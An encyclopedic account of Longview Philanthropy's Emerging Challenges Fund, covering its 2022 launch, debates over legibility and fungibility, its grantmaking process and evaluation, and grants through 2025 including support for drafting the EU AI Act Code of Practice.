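# Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund for AI, biosecurity and nuclear risks

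## Longview Philanthropy and the launch of the fund in 2022

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) pooled donations to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale. Longview Philanthropy managed the fund, and professional grantmakers chose which organisations received money for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The fund opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and took its later name in November 2023. Longview closed it to new donations in 2026. By then, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, according to the closure notice on Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page.

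Longview mainly advises people who give away large sums, and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepted gifts of any size, was a sideline. Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018, according to its *About* page, and it now has offices in London, Washington and San Francisco. Its advice is free to donors because other donors pay its running costs. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes its fullest service, which is for people giving over $1 million a year and combines teaching, grant recommendations and reports on results.

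The idea for the fund came from Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving and is best known for a pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income. Michael Townsend, then a researcher there, explained in a later assessment of the fund, *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), that Giving What We Can saw a need for an option that supported larger and more easily understood projects. It asked Longview to run the grantmaking because of Longview's reputation and similar aims. Longview chose the grants, while Giving What We Can took the donations and, until November 2023, wrote the fund's public reports.

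The launch's timing was partly due to *What We Owe The Future*, a book by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can. It was published in the United States on 16 August 2022, five days after the fund's announcement, and argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris (2022) predicted that the idea would become much more mainstream and asked what its new adherents should do. They thought many could contribute most through their careers, but that for perhaps most people the simplest way to contribute was to donate.

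### The design announced in August 2022

The fund's scope covered work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned AI (systems that act against human interests), and work that promotes or develops longtermist ideas. After the fund was renamed, Giving What We Can described the scope as risk reduction alone.

Within that scope, Longview was to apply two criteria. The first, legibility, required an organisation to have a "compelling and transparent case" for its cost-effectiveness that most donors interested in longtermism could understand without specialist knowledge. The second was whether the organisation would benefit from having many funders. For instance, a group that explains longtermism to the public may be more persuasive if thousands of people fund it than if one foundation does.

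The 2022 wording joined the tests with "and/or", so an organisation could qualify on either. In its 2024 report, Longview preferred projects that met its usual criteria and passed both tests. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), Longview wrote that grantees "must have" a public case, and that they passed the test of many funders "often, though not always". By then, Longview valued having many donors because some organisations need to show that neither a major funder nor the industry controls them.

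Townsend and colleagues named four examples of likely recipients: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemic preparedness; the Council on Strategic Risks, whose work includes nuclear weapons policy; the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group; and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. All four were established institutions, which set the fund apart from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members. The LTFF, part of a group of funds called EA Funds, mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations, and outsiders often needed a good deal of background to understand their purpose. Townsend wrote in the comments under the announcement that EA Funds had considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" but, as he understood it, lacked the capacity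 to run one.

Organisations could not apply for money, though Townsend said that Longview and Giving What We Can would review this within the first year. Longview initially planned to make grants about once a quarter, but did not keep to that pace beyond the first round. By December 2022 the plan was to publish a report roughly every six months, and Giving What We Can acknowledged in *Longtermism Fund* (2023) that the next one was two months late.

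Townsend and colleagues wrote that in the best case the new fund could follow a similar path to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health and was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year from over 100,000 donors. GiveWell had raised a record $595 million in 2021, according to Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022*. The ECF granted $3.5 million over its whole life, about 0.6% of GiveWell's 2021 total.

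### Legibility and the best grants

The announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include many grantmakers and researchers in this field. Within hours, the forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that a legibility test might help longtermist giving grow while screening off some opportunities. He asked whether the founders expected the best grants to fall above or below their bar for legibility, and said his own intuition was below.

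A commenter called Linch replied that the drawback is smaller than it looks, because a skilled grantmaker who finds an excellent project that is hard to explain can pass it to a funder that doesn't require an easily explained case. Townsend agreed that this was the plan. Caleb, of EA Funds, who had been involved in some of the decisions behind the launch, added that excellent projects that were hard to explain already had good funding options in the LTFF and a regranting programme financed by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange.

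Townsend distinguished cost-effectiveness, meaning the good done per dollar, from total benefit. On cost-effectiveness, he thought he might share Sempere's intuition that some of the LTFF's small grants would beat a typical grant from the new fund. Legibility could sometimes help, though, because some organisations would rather take money from a fund with many donors and an open rationale. He was more confident about total benefit. He had looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation working on the same risks, and the FTX Future Fund, and judged that a significant share of their longtermist grants would pass the legibility test. The new fund would therefore have plenty of good work to support, even if the very best was elsewhere. In 2023, after studying the LTFF and the new fund in more depth, he withdrew his concession about the LTFF.

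Referral is a reasonable answer for the projects as long as other funders have money to spare, but that condition proved fragile. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, three months after the forum exchange, and the LTFF closed in 2026. Referral also does little for a donor who suspects that Sempere was right, since that donor's gift still goes to the more legible project. The gift can help the less legible project only indirectly, by covering costs another funder would have paid and so freeing that funder to take more unusual bets. Townsend expected something similar, with individual donors paying for a larger share of the legible work and large funders for a larger share of the rest. The defence of the legibility test therefore depends on the same mechanism as the other main objection to the fund.

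### Fungibility

That objection concerns fungibility, the degree to which one funder's grant leads other funders to give the recipient less and spend the money elsewhere. Townsend and colleagues raised the objection themselves and conceded that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by cutting their own.

In a hypothetical case, a research institute seeks $500,000, a foundation plans to provide all of it, and the ECF then grants the institute $100,000. If the foundation reduces its own grant to $400,000, the institute still receives $500,000, and the ECF's grant only frees $100,000 for the foundation to spend elsewhere. If the foundation reduces its grant by only $60,000, the institute receives $540,000. The ECF's grant then pays for $40,000 of extra work at the institute, and the other $60,000 in effect goes to whatever the foundation funds next.

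How much this is worth to an ECF donor depends on how the donor values the foundation's next choice. If the donor thinks a dollar spent there does as much good as 90 cents spent at the institute, the $100,000 does as much good, by the donor's estimate, as $94,000 of wholly additional money for the institute. The equivalent falls to $70,000 if the donor values that dollar at 50 cents, and to $40,000 if the donor sees no value in the foundation's other projects.

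Townsend and colleagues first replied, in effect, that the rate is high. They argued that freeing the resources of other funders in the field is good because those funders spend well. They acknowledged that people whose values differ from those of Open Philanthropy or of Longview's other work may not want to donate. Donors can only partly check whether their values match. Giving What We Can later suggested reading Open Philanthropy's published grants, but noted that many of Longview's recommendations are not public.

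They also argued that individual donors should leave niche areas to specialist funders and support the many organisations that would prefer a large pool of individual donors to a single foundation. Where a recipient needs a broad base of donors, replacing a foundation's dollar with one from the fund does some good even if the recipient's total funding stays the same. This is probably the best argument for a fund of this design, but it applies only to recipients that benefit from having many funders.

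The remaining replies are weaker. Townsend and colleagues pointed out that the FTX Future Fund had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round, and inferred that more money would let funders lower the bar and support good projects that were going unfunded. An acceptance rate does not show how good the rejected applications were, though the shortage of money became more pressing when FTX collapsed soon afterwards. They also hoped that a larger fund could one day afford its own research and find projects that nobody else would have funded. The fund never grew to that size, and in late 2025 Longview was still planning to spend ECF donations on organisations from its general investigations. Their last point, that a fund lets small donors coordinate through expert grantmakers, supports pooled giving in general but does not address fungibility.

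### The fund managers

The announcement did not name the fund's managers, so donors had to look for short profiles of them on Giving What We Can's website. Two of the announcement's three authors, Simran Dhaliwal and Kit Harris, worked at Longview. Harris led grant investigations in AI and biosecurity there and has since moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Kit Harris* page. Carl Robichaud was working for Longview on contract at the time of the launch and was due to join full-time the following month to build a programme on nuclear weapons. Dhaliwal had been co-chief executive and later held the post alone. By 2026 the fund had four managers, and Longview published their biographies.

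| Manager in 2026 | Role at Longview | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Simran Dhaliwal | Chief executive; coordinates research, grantmaking and advice | Research analyst at Goldman Sachs |
| Carl Robichaud | Director of the nuclear weapons policy programme | Led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for over a decade |
| Matthew Gentzel | Programme officer, nuclear weapons policy | Policy researcher with OpenAI; director of research and analysis at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
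| Zach Freitas-Groff | Programme officer, AI | PhD in economics at Stanford; research on global poverty |

Sempere also asked about the managers, saying that none of those profiled in 2022 seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity and that AI grants can be especially hard to evaluate. Townsend answered that everyone at Longview contributed to the fund's decisions. In areas outside the managers' expertise, such as AI and biosecurity, he said, grants would be heavily informed by people who had it, including staff at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

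That was a fair description of how a small team can work in technical fields, but it meant that the fund would rely on advice from some funders whose money its grants were likely to replace. In 2022, the fund did not offer donors a second, independent opinion on AI projects. The gap in AI later narrowed. Freitas-Groff joined the managers, Gentzel had worked on AI policy before turning to nuclear weapons, and Longview Philanthropy now lists ten people in its AI programme. It lists four in its nuclear programme and has no separate biosecurity team, and biosecurity is not the main field of any of the fund's four managers.

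### From Longview's research to a grant

The fund had no research staff of its own, so the quality of its grants depended on Longview Philanthropy's general process, which its *Grantmaking* page describes. Longview starts with whole fields, looking for problems that would matter enormously if solved, that allow quick progress, and that other funders neglect. It then looks for the parts of each field where extra money would achieve the most. Before COVID-19, for example, this process led it to projects on faster vaccine production.

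Staff and outside experts then draw up a longlist of promising projects, and Longview investigates the best of them in two stages. In the first stage, the investigator identifies the largest effects the grant would have and the premises behind the case for it. The investigator also considers the competence of the key people, the track record of similar work, cost-effectiveness, possible harms and how the project might fail. Another question is what would happen to the project if Longview did not recommend funding, which should reveal whether another funder is ready to pay.

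In the second stage, the investigator settles any issues left open by the first, sets the final budget, addresses new information, and writes down concrete predictions about the grant's effects. In a 2023 evaluation, Townsend found that these predictions were optional in practice but otherwise judged the process solid. Longview also had no fixed numerical bar for funding. It roughly ranked the available opportunities against one another and funded the highest-ranked ones, because it believed it made few enough grants to keep track of them this way.

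A project goes forward only if at least two team members consider it exceptional. Longview then writes a report for the donors it advises, setting out the case for the grant and the best case against it. As due diligence before payment, staff examine the recipient's governance, confirm its registration with the relevant regulator and ask about any major changes ahead. The recipient signs for the funds and agrees to answer later questions. At regular check-ins, Longview asks whether the grant has made the world better, how it has performed against expectations, and whether Longview would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

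In its December 2022 report on the ECF's first round of grants, Giving What We Can explained that Longview first identified the most cost-effective opportunities for all its donors, then selected those that fitted the fund's scope. Longview also spread that round's money across several causes, because even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk offered the best use of the next dollar. The size of each grant depended on how much the fund had received and how much the recipient needed.

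In 2022, before the ECF had made any grants, Longview Philanthropy announced $1.6 million for the Council on Strategic Risks as the first grant of its new nuclear programme. Longview said it chose the council because it concentrated on the most extreme nuclear risks, proposed concrete policies to reduce the danger of escalation, and had strong networks among US national and international security experts. In December the ECF gave the council another $15,000, less than 1% of the earlier sum, and Longview gave the fund's donors the same three reasons for the grant.

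## First grants and Giving What We Can's evaluation, 2022 to 2023

Giving What We Can announced the four grants in the fund's first round on 20 December 2022. By then 295 donors had given over $175,000, and Longview allocated $175,000 of it. The smallest grant, $15,000, went to the Council on Strategic Risks for policy development, advocacy and fellowships.

The largest grant, $70,000, went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI for graduate students, affiliated researchers and their research infrastructure. Longview chose the centre for its record of training alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and of building the field in universities. SecureBio received $60,000 for research scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit. Its leader, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, invented gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Longview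 chose SecureBio because it focused intensely on the most extreme biological risks and had already developed promising methods.

The remaining $30,000 went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for researchers and support staff on a team studying questions such as how much to invest in new longtermist causes. Longview cited the organisation's record of research that helps people make decisions. Giving What We Can listed the fund's first nine grants and classed only this one as promoting longtermist ideas, while the other eight each funded work on a particular risk.

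AI received 40% of the round, biosecurity 34% and nuclear weapons 9%. The fund split the money this way to hedge against uncertainty about which risk to tackle first and to represent how it might divide money in future. Giving What We Can thought the mix would show donors the range of work available. The fund expected to keep spreading its money, but would probably favour one cause if its opportunities were notably and persistently more cost-effective than the others. Giving What We Can did not define how large or lasting the difference had to be, and Longview had no common measure of benefit with which to detect it.

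### The August 2023 round

By August 2023 the fund had 598 donors, who had given more than $750,000 in total. The average per donor had risen from about $590 in December to about $1,250. Longview allocated $562,000 to five projects, bringing the total for both rounds to $737,000, nearly everything the fund had raised.

Giving What We Can described the plans for each grant at the time. Longview Philanthropy later published one-line summaries of the results alongside the fund's 2024 report. The last column of the table paraphrases these summaries, which are Longview's own account of its grants.

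| Recipient | Amount | Planned use | Result, according to Longview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000 | Staff and possibly computing | Automated AI evaluations |
| Harvard University | $110,000 | A computing cluster, and graduate students or postdoctoral fellows | Investigated language models' beliefs and guardrails |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), biosecurity programme | $100,000 | Mainly an expert workshop, with some staff time | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention |
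| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Part of the salary of a director of research and administration | Supplemented research funding on global catastrophic biological risks |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Workshops and staff time | Revealed that escalation risks are highly uncertain |

ARC Evals was then a young project within the Alignment Research Center. It tested new AI systems before their release to see whether they could do catastrophic things, and had already examined GPT-4 with OpenAI and Claude with Anthropic. The wider plan was to require strong guarantees from the developer of any system that proved dangerous, but ARC Evals worked mainly on the tests. Longview cited the project's strong plan and promising early progress. ARC Evals needed millions of dollars over the following 18 months, so the ECF could cover only a small part of its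 budget.

The Harvard grant supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who work on interpretability, the study of how AI systems function internally. Longview relied on excellent reviews of their earlier research.

NTI's project was a workshop where specialists would recommend ways to discourage governments from developing biological weapons. Longview thought it was probably the most promising of the NTI biosecurity team's unfunded projects, and NTI had run similar ones before. SoGive, a charity research group, had recently published a post about NTI's financial reserves. In a footnote to the forum version of the grants report, Giving What We Can replied that the post was not directly relevant, because the grant was restricted to work that was unlikely to go ahead without it. That holds only if NTI would not have drawn on its reserves for the workshop, which the fund's donors could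 not check.

The case for funding the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics also depended on a gap in its funding. The US government and large foundations paid for most of its work but generally restricted their money to direct research, and the centre said it could struggle to fund an administrative post. Longview had reviewed the centre several times in the previous few years and believed a good administrator would make all its research more productive. That research included early work on the value of deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines.

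James Acton and Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, planned to bring together experts on nuclear security and risk analysis. The experts would map the ways a conflict could escalate to nuclear war, try to estimate how likely each was, and compare policies that might prevent such escalation. Longview chose the project because it dealt directly with the most extreme nuclear risks and because policymakers took the team's analysis seriously.

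Some of Longview's one-line results are more informative for donors than others. The entry for the disease centre describes what the money was for but no effect on pandemic risk. The NTI entry is a large claim for a grant that paid mostly for one workshop, especially since the Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972. Carnegie's result is a fairly modest research finding for a project that set out to estimate likelihoods. Longview's list covers only grants made in 2023, so it has no results for the first round.

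The ARC Evals, Harvard and Carnegie projects also received money from Longview's nuclear fund or from partners acting on Longview's advice, so it is hard to credit the ECF with their results. The two biosecurity grants, about a third of the round, are more likely to have supported work that would otherwise have gone unfunded, because Longview gave a specific reason to think both would struggle to find other money.

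The August report was late partly because the grants were paid late and Giving What We Can had chosen to wait until all five recipients had passed due diligence. It admitted that it should not have promised in December 2022 to pay the first round in January, because the checks and grant agreements were still unfinished.

### How the 2023 evaluation worked

In 2023 Giving What We Can began evaluating the organisations whose advice it passed on to donors. It asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators it should examine. According to Townsend, six named Longview as an evaluator they did not yet rely on but might after a favourable review. Only the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, received more mentions.

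*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes Giving What We Can's method. The researchers requested information, identified the questions that would determine whether to rely on an organisation, and asked the organisation to comment on them. They then investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

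Townsend wrote the ECF evaluation with extensive input from his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers. Because many of the fund's grants would replace other funders' money, they also examined Longview's wider grantmaking. Longview showed them some private material on every ECF grant. For several grants, this was almost the entire internal case. For the rest, it was what Longview had told donors, which usually omitted some points its staff had considered. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past Longview grants or investigations, along with internal guidance and an annotated list of advisers. Longview withheld some sensitive details.

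Neither researcher had deep expertise across the field. They asked outside reviewers to comment on a draft, but Townsend wrote that they should have consulted experts earlier. They also saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded, so they had little basis for judging how well it rejects weak proposals.

### Two anonymised grants

Townsend described two grants in detail without naming the recipients. The first was an ECF grant in a technical field, which another funder had referred to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best qualified people for the task, and discussed the project with its previous funder. It obtained references for the people involved, considered what would happen without the grant, and made some funding conditional on the first year's performance. The evaluators looked for missing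 considerations and faulty inferences and found no significant ones. But they had no direct experience of the field and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

The second grant was several years old and came from outside the ECF. The evaluators knew the recipient and could judge this case better. Longview had discussed possible conflicts of interest, reviewed the recipient's own impact evaluation, and asked why its past success might not continue. Several funders were interested, so Longview calculated a contribution meant to keep each from holding back in the hope that another would pay. The evaluators could not check the calculation because Longview had redacted it. They also noticed that Longview had recorded only good points about the track records of the people it was funding.

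Longview had made specific forecasts about this recipient but never fully checked them. The evaluators did so using public information and found that the recipient had performed at least as well as the forecasts implied. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that Longview's judgement leads to good results, but one successful grant is weak evidence of how often its forecasts come true.

### Strengths and weaknesses in Longview's grantmaking

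The breadth of Longview's network surprised the evaluators. For many of the grants they saw, outside advisers had directly discussed the case for and against funding. This partly answered Nuño Sempere's concern, raised at the launch, that the fund's managers lacked expertise in AI and biosecurity. Townsend also found it easy to follow how the funded projects were supposed to reduce risks. He was especially impressed by how Longview identified the most important considerations and explained how they led to a decision.

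The evaluators had less evidence on coordination with other funders. They saw references to cases in which Longview and another funder had set grant sizes together or shared their reasoning. Townsend was confident that Longview was in direct contact with other funders, but said he had not checked detailed examples. This gap is significant because the argument that donors should not mind replacing other funders' money depends on those funders coordinating well and spending what they save on good projects.

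In at least one investigation, Longview also gave very little thought to the size of the grant. The amount of written reasoning varied widely, although the evaluators could not tell whether Longview had done less work on some grants or shared less of it. Larger grants tended to have more reasoning, which is a sensible use of staff time. Longview checked its forecasts only when it considered renewing a grant, so it did not routinely learn from predictions about projects it funded only once.

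Townsend also raised the concern that Longview had no fixed bar for funding, which several other evaluators, including the LTFF, used to keep their decisions consistent. Longview replied that a bar takes a lot of work to set and maintain, because it has to change with the money in reserve and expected future opportunities, and that staff could use that time to find or investigate grants. It said it would reconsider if it began making many more grants, and Townsend accepted that its approach might be right for its circumstances. Longview's reasoning is reasonable for an organisation ranking a short list of its own options, but less helpful to a donor who wants to compare its weakest successful proposal with another funder's.

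The criticism most relevant to donors was that the fund's public reports left out the possible downsides of grants, which Longview almost always considered in its internal documents. This was awkward for a fund that selected grants partly because donors could understand the case for them. Townsend placed much of the blame on Giving What We Can, which had written the reports, and urged Longview to be more even-handed when it took over. He noted that the LTFF published less information overall but gave a more balanced picture. A commenter on Giving What We Can's summary of the evaluations suggested that Longview could publish more of its reasoning with little extra work.

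### The conflict of interest and the new name

Giving What We Can had initiated and promoted the fund it was evaluating. It and Longview also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed these connections near the start of the evaluation. He had also co-written the fund's launch announcement and defended the fund in its comments.

Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications and Longview took full ownership. The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can wrote to its past donors on 28 November 2023. The change did not affect how Longview chose grants. Townsend said it was unclear at first whether the evaluation covered only the fund or all of Longview, partly because the fund's future was uncertain. He acknowledged that Giving What We Can had then been slow to settle the question.

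The handover removed a continuing conflict of interest, but the evaluators were still not independent of a fund their organisation had helped to design. In the same round, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, which shows that approval was not automatic. This is only limited reassurance about the ECF, because the evaluators' own organisation had come up with the idea for it.

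Giving What We Can was launching a Risks and Resilience Fund as a default choice for people with varied values who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. It had asked for the ECF in 2022 with much the same purpose in mind. Townsend considered this similarity another reason to recommend the ECF, but repeated his warning about the conflict of interest.

The ECF's status as a "top-rated fund" meant that it had passed Giving What We Can's review and that the researchers knew of no clearly better option. Giving What We Can had at first looked for evaluators that "reliably" found the most cost-effective opportunities, but it changed this test after outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet it if it was taken literally. The researchers had evaluated only the ECF and the LTFF in this field, and had not yet examined the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, another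 organisation that advises donors.

### Comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made many more grants than the ECF. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The ECF's first nine grants averaged about $82,000. With fewer grants to consider, Longview could spend more time investigating and explaining each one.

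Besides favouring individuals and new projects, the LTFF gave a larger share of its grants to work on AI risk than the ECF did. Townsend also thought a donation to the LTFF was more likely to pay for work that would otherwise go unfunded. A donation to the ECF was, in his view, more likely to replace money from Open Philanthropy or Longview's own major donors, though he did not necessarily see that as a drawback.

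The ECF did better on process. The evaluators wanted the LTFF to record more and better reasoning for its grants and to answer applicants faster. They attributed both problems mainly to applications growing faster than the LTFF's capacity to assess them. But they thought the LTFF attracted high-quality applicants and could use much more money, and Townsend warned that the ECF's better process did not imply better grants. A hasty grant to a project with no other backer may achieve more than a carefully investigated grant to one that another funder would have supported anyway.

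The evaluators found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, so they recommended both and divided the new Risks and Resilience Fund's money equally between them. They expected both funds to be able to handle the new money, since Longview and the LTFF had each shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year. The equal split is not evidence that the funds were equally cost-effective, since one could have been several times better than the other without the evaluation detecting it.

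Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page lists the payments that followed. The first round, in early 2024, divided $111,248 and £15,807 between the two funds, and the second, that summer, divided $100,789 and £66,882. Some later transfers reached the funds months apart, but the totals remained equal. By July 2026, each fund had received about $725,000, £216,000 and €61,000 through the listed rounds and transfers, together worth roughly $1 million.

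Townsend had written that Giving What We Can might change the split if its payments became a large proportion of either fund's grantmaking. $1 million equalled more than a quarter of everything the ECF had granted by the time Longview announced the fund's closure, although some of the money had yet to be granted in the final round. The split was meant to last only until the next evaluation, but *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* still listed a new look at both funds as a future plan.

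## Grants under Longview's own reporting, December 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, a month after Longview took over the fund's public reports, the ECF made three grants totaling $170,000. Longview later reported the result of each in one line, as it did for the August grants.

The largest grant, $100,000, went to FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Longview reported that it "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI", meaning systems that outperform the best people at a task. In the best-known example, FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues trained a program to exploit blind spots in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won nearly every game against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. The researchers first published this in 2022, so the ECF's grant can only have helped with later work. FAR.AI has since announced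 about 300 times as much funding as the ECF's grant, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 for work on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air and on surfaces and appears to be safe for people. Lamps in public buildings could slow an outbreak before anyone had identified the germ or developed a vaccine. According to a copy of Longview's former fund page on the grant search service Granted AI, Blueprint would commission research on how much the light reduces transmission and how safe it is. Longview later reported that the grant had "catalysed" Project AIR, a plan for far-UVC. The plan is progress towards using the technology, but Longview's summary includes no findings on transmission or safety.

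The remaining $20,000 went to Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute for work on bias in nuclear decisions. A leader who receives warning of an attack may have only minutes to respond, and stress or faulty intuition could distort the choice. Longview summarizes the result as "Protected nuclear decisions from bias", which reads more like the purpose of the research than something a $20,000 project could achieve.

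Despite Townsend's advice to report downsides, Longview mentioned no downside or disappointing result for any grant in its 2024 announcement or its November 2025 post to donors, though both were short introductions to longer annual reports.

### The EU AI Act's Code of Practice

The fund granted $1,293,000 in 2024, more than in its three earlier rounds combined. Six European civil society organisations shared $733,000 (57%) of this, which Longview described as emergency support for work on the EU AI Act. All six were invited to help draft the Act's Code of Practice. Longview's announcement omits their names and individual amounts.

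The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code sets out specific ways to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

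The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, began the drafting process in September 2024 with about a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and other groups. Independent experts led four working groups and wrote three drafts. Participants commented on each draft in writing and discussed it in meetings. To take part, a small charity therefore needed someone with legal or technical knowledge who could study a long document and respond within weeks.

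Longview thought this expertise was vital and that donors could easily see why. The case is strong, because officials can make broad legal duties weak or demanding when they write the details. The European AI & Society Fund, a separate fund that supports public interest groups working on AI in Europe, made a similar argument in *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*. It warned that without these groups, industry could "slacken rules and widen loopholes" over the following two years. The fund's report, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), described civil society's resources as scarce and urged organisations to divide the work according to their strengths.

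Speed was another reason for using the ECF. When Longview recommended a grant to a major donor, it had to wait for the donor to decide, but the ECF already held its donors' money. In its 2025 post, Longview told donors that the fund could act on urgent opportunities "within days".

The timing of another funder's programme suggests that this was useful. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for Proposals* offered to pay organisations for work on the Act, including time spent on the Code's sub-committees. The deadline was 10 November 2024, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities. The AI Office published the first draft of the Code four days later, so successful applicants could hardly have used the money to prepare for it. The programme was also smaller, with €400,000 in total and at most €60,000 per organisation, while the ECF's six grants averaged about $122,000.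 The programme's focus on social justice may also have made it a poor fit for groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risks.

Longview's announcement did not include the dates it paid the six organisations, so donors could not tell how much time the ECF saved. The fund had made late payments in its first two rounds despite having money in the bank.

Longview also wanted the organisations to have diverse funding so that they could remain "credibly independent from any single interest group". The companies that the Code would govern took part in drafting it, and a group that relied on one of them for money would have struggled to present itself as a neutral critic. The ECF's money came from many individuals, so no company or foundation could threaten to withdraw all of it. But the ECF did more to make the organisations independent of industry than of philanthropy, because Longview alone chose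 the recipients. An organisation hoping for another grant had as much reason to please Longview as it would have had to please a foundation, and all six now shared a funder.

These grants also changed how Longview explained the fund's value. The founders had expected ECF grants to replace other funders' money in many cases, but by 2024 Longview was telling donors that the fund aimed to find gaps that others "cannot or will not fill". Giving What We Can kept the earlier warning on its page about the fund. Each description can be accurate for some grants. The EU grants are the clearest example of a gap, because the organisations needed money sooner than many funders could provide it. Longview said it wanted the EU grants to exemplify the fund's strategy.

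### What became of the Code

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, and signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

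This was a good result by the ECF's standards, because the Code deals directly with several of the risks the fund existed to reduce and most of the leading Western developers accepted it. The six organisations' contribution is much harder to judge, because they were a tiny fraction of the participants and companies were lobbying at the same time. Comparing each organisation's comments on a draft with the changes in the next one would be a useful test. Longview's 2024 announcement could not report such results because drafting was still under way.

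The Code's effect also depends on enforcement, which the Act allowed to begin in August 2026. Before then, Founders Pledge warned that the AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce the safety standards and that nonprofits helping it needed money soon. It listed a $500,000 grant to one of these nonprofits, FAR.AI, to develop tests the AI Office would use to check whether AI models manipulate people. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* also describes the laboratory's three-year project with the AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Philanthropy was helping to pay for enforcement as well as drafting, and the ECF's spending on the Code could achieve little if enforcement failed.

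### The other grants of 2024

The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 to promote non-nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging attacks without threatening to use nuclear weapons. A country might do this by strengthening its conventional forces or making an attack unlikely to succeed. Governments that can rely on such methods have less reason to build new nuclear weapons or use them early in a war.

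The grant was 14 times the $15,000 the council had received in the fund's first round. The council was the only organisation that Longview named as a recipient in more than one round, and its total of $225,000 was slightly more than METR's single grant. Longview argued that nuclear policy needed donors because philanthropic funding for it had halved, to less than $40 million a year. This supports giving to the field, but it does not explain why the council should receive so much of the ECF's nuclear money, especially after Longview had announced a much larger grant for it in 2022.

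Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, received $50,000 to organize "Track II" dialogues between the United States and China. In these meetings, academics, former officials and other experts discuss matters their governments may find hard to raise formally. Participants can test ideas and pass them on to officials, though they cannot make agreements for their countries.

Pacific Forum also had support from a large foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which renewed its general funding for two years in December 2024, partly to support US-China dialogues on nuclear topics (Carnegie, *Pacific Forum International*, 2024). The ECF may have paid for extra meetings or a different subject, but its grant to Pacific Forum is a weaker example of money that others would not provide than the EU grants are.

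The other two grants, of $150,000 each, went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in the US government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises on AI and biosecurity policy. Both had good reason to want many funders, since officials may be wary of advice or staff from an organisation that depends on one wealthy donor. But in its announcement, Longview described each grant in only a few words and did not say whether either organisation was short of money.

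### The 2025 grants

Longview Philanthropy reported that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. It made six grants that year. The November 2025 post describes them by theme and leaves the names and amounts to the fund's annual report.

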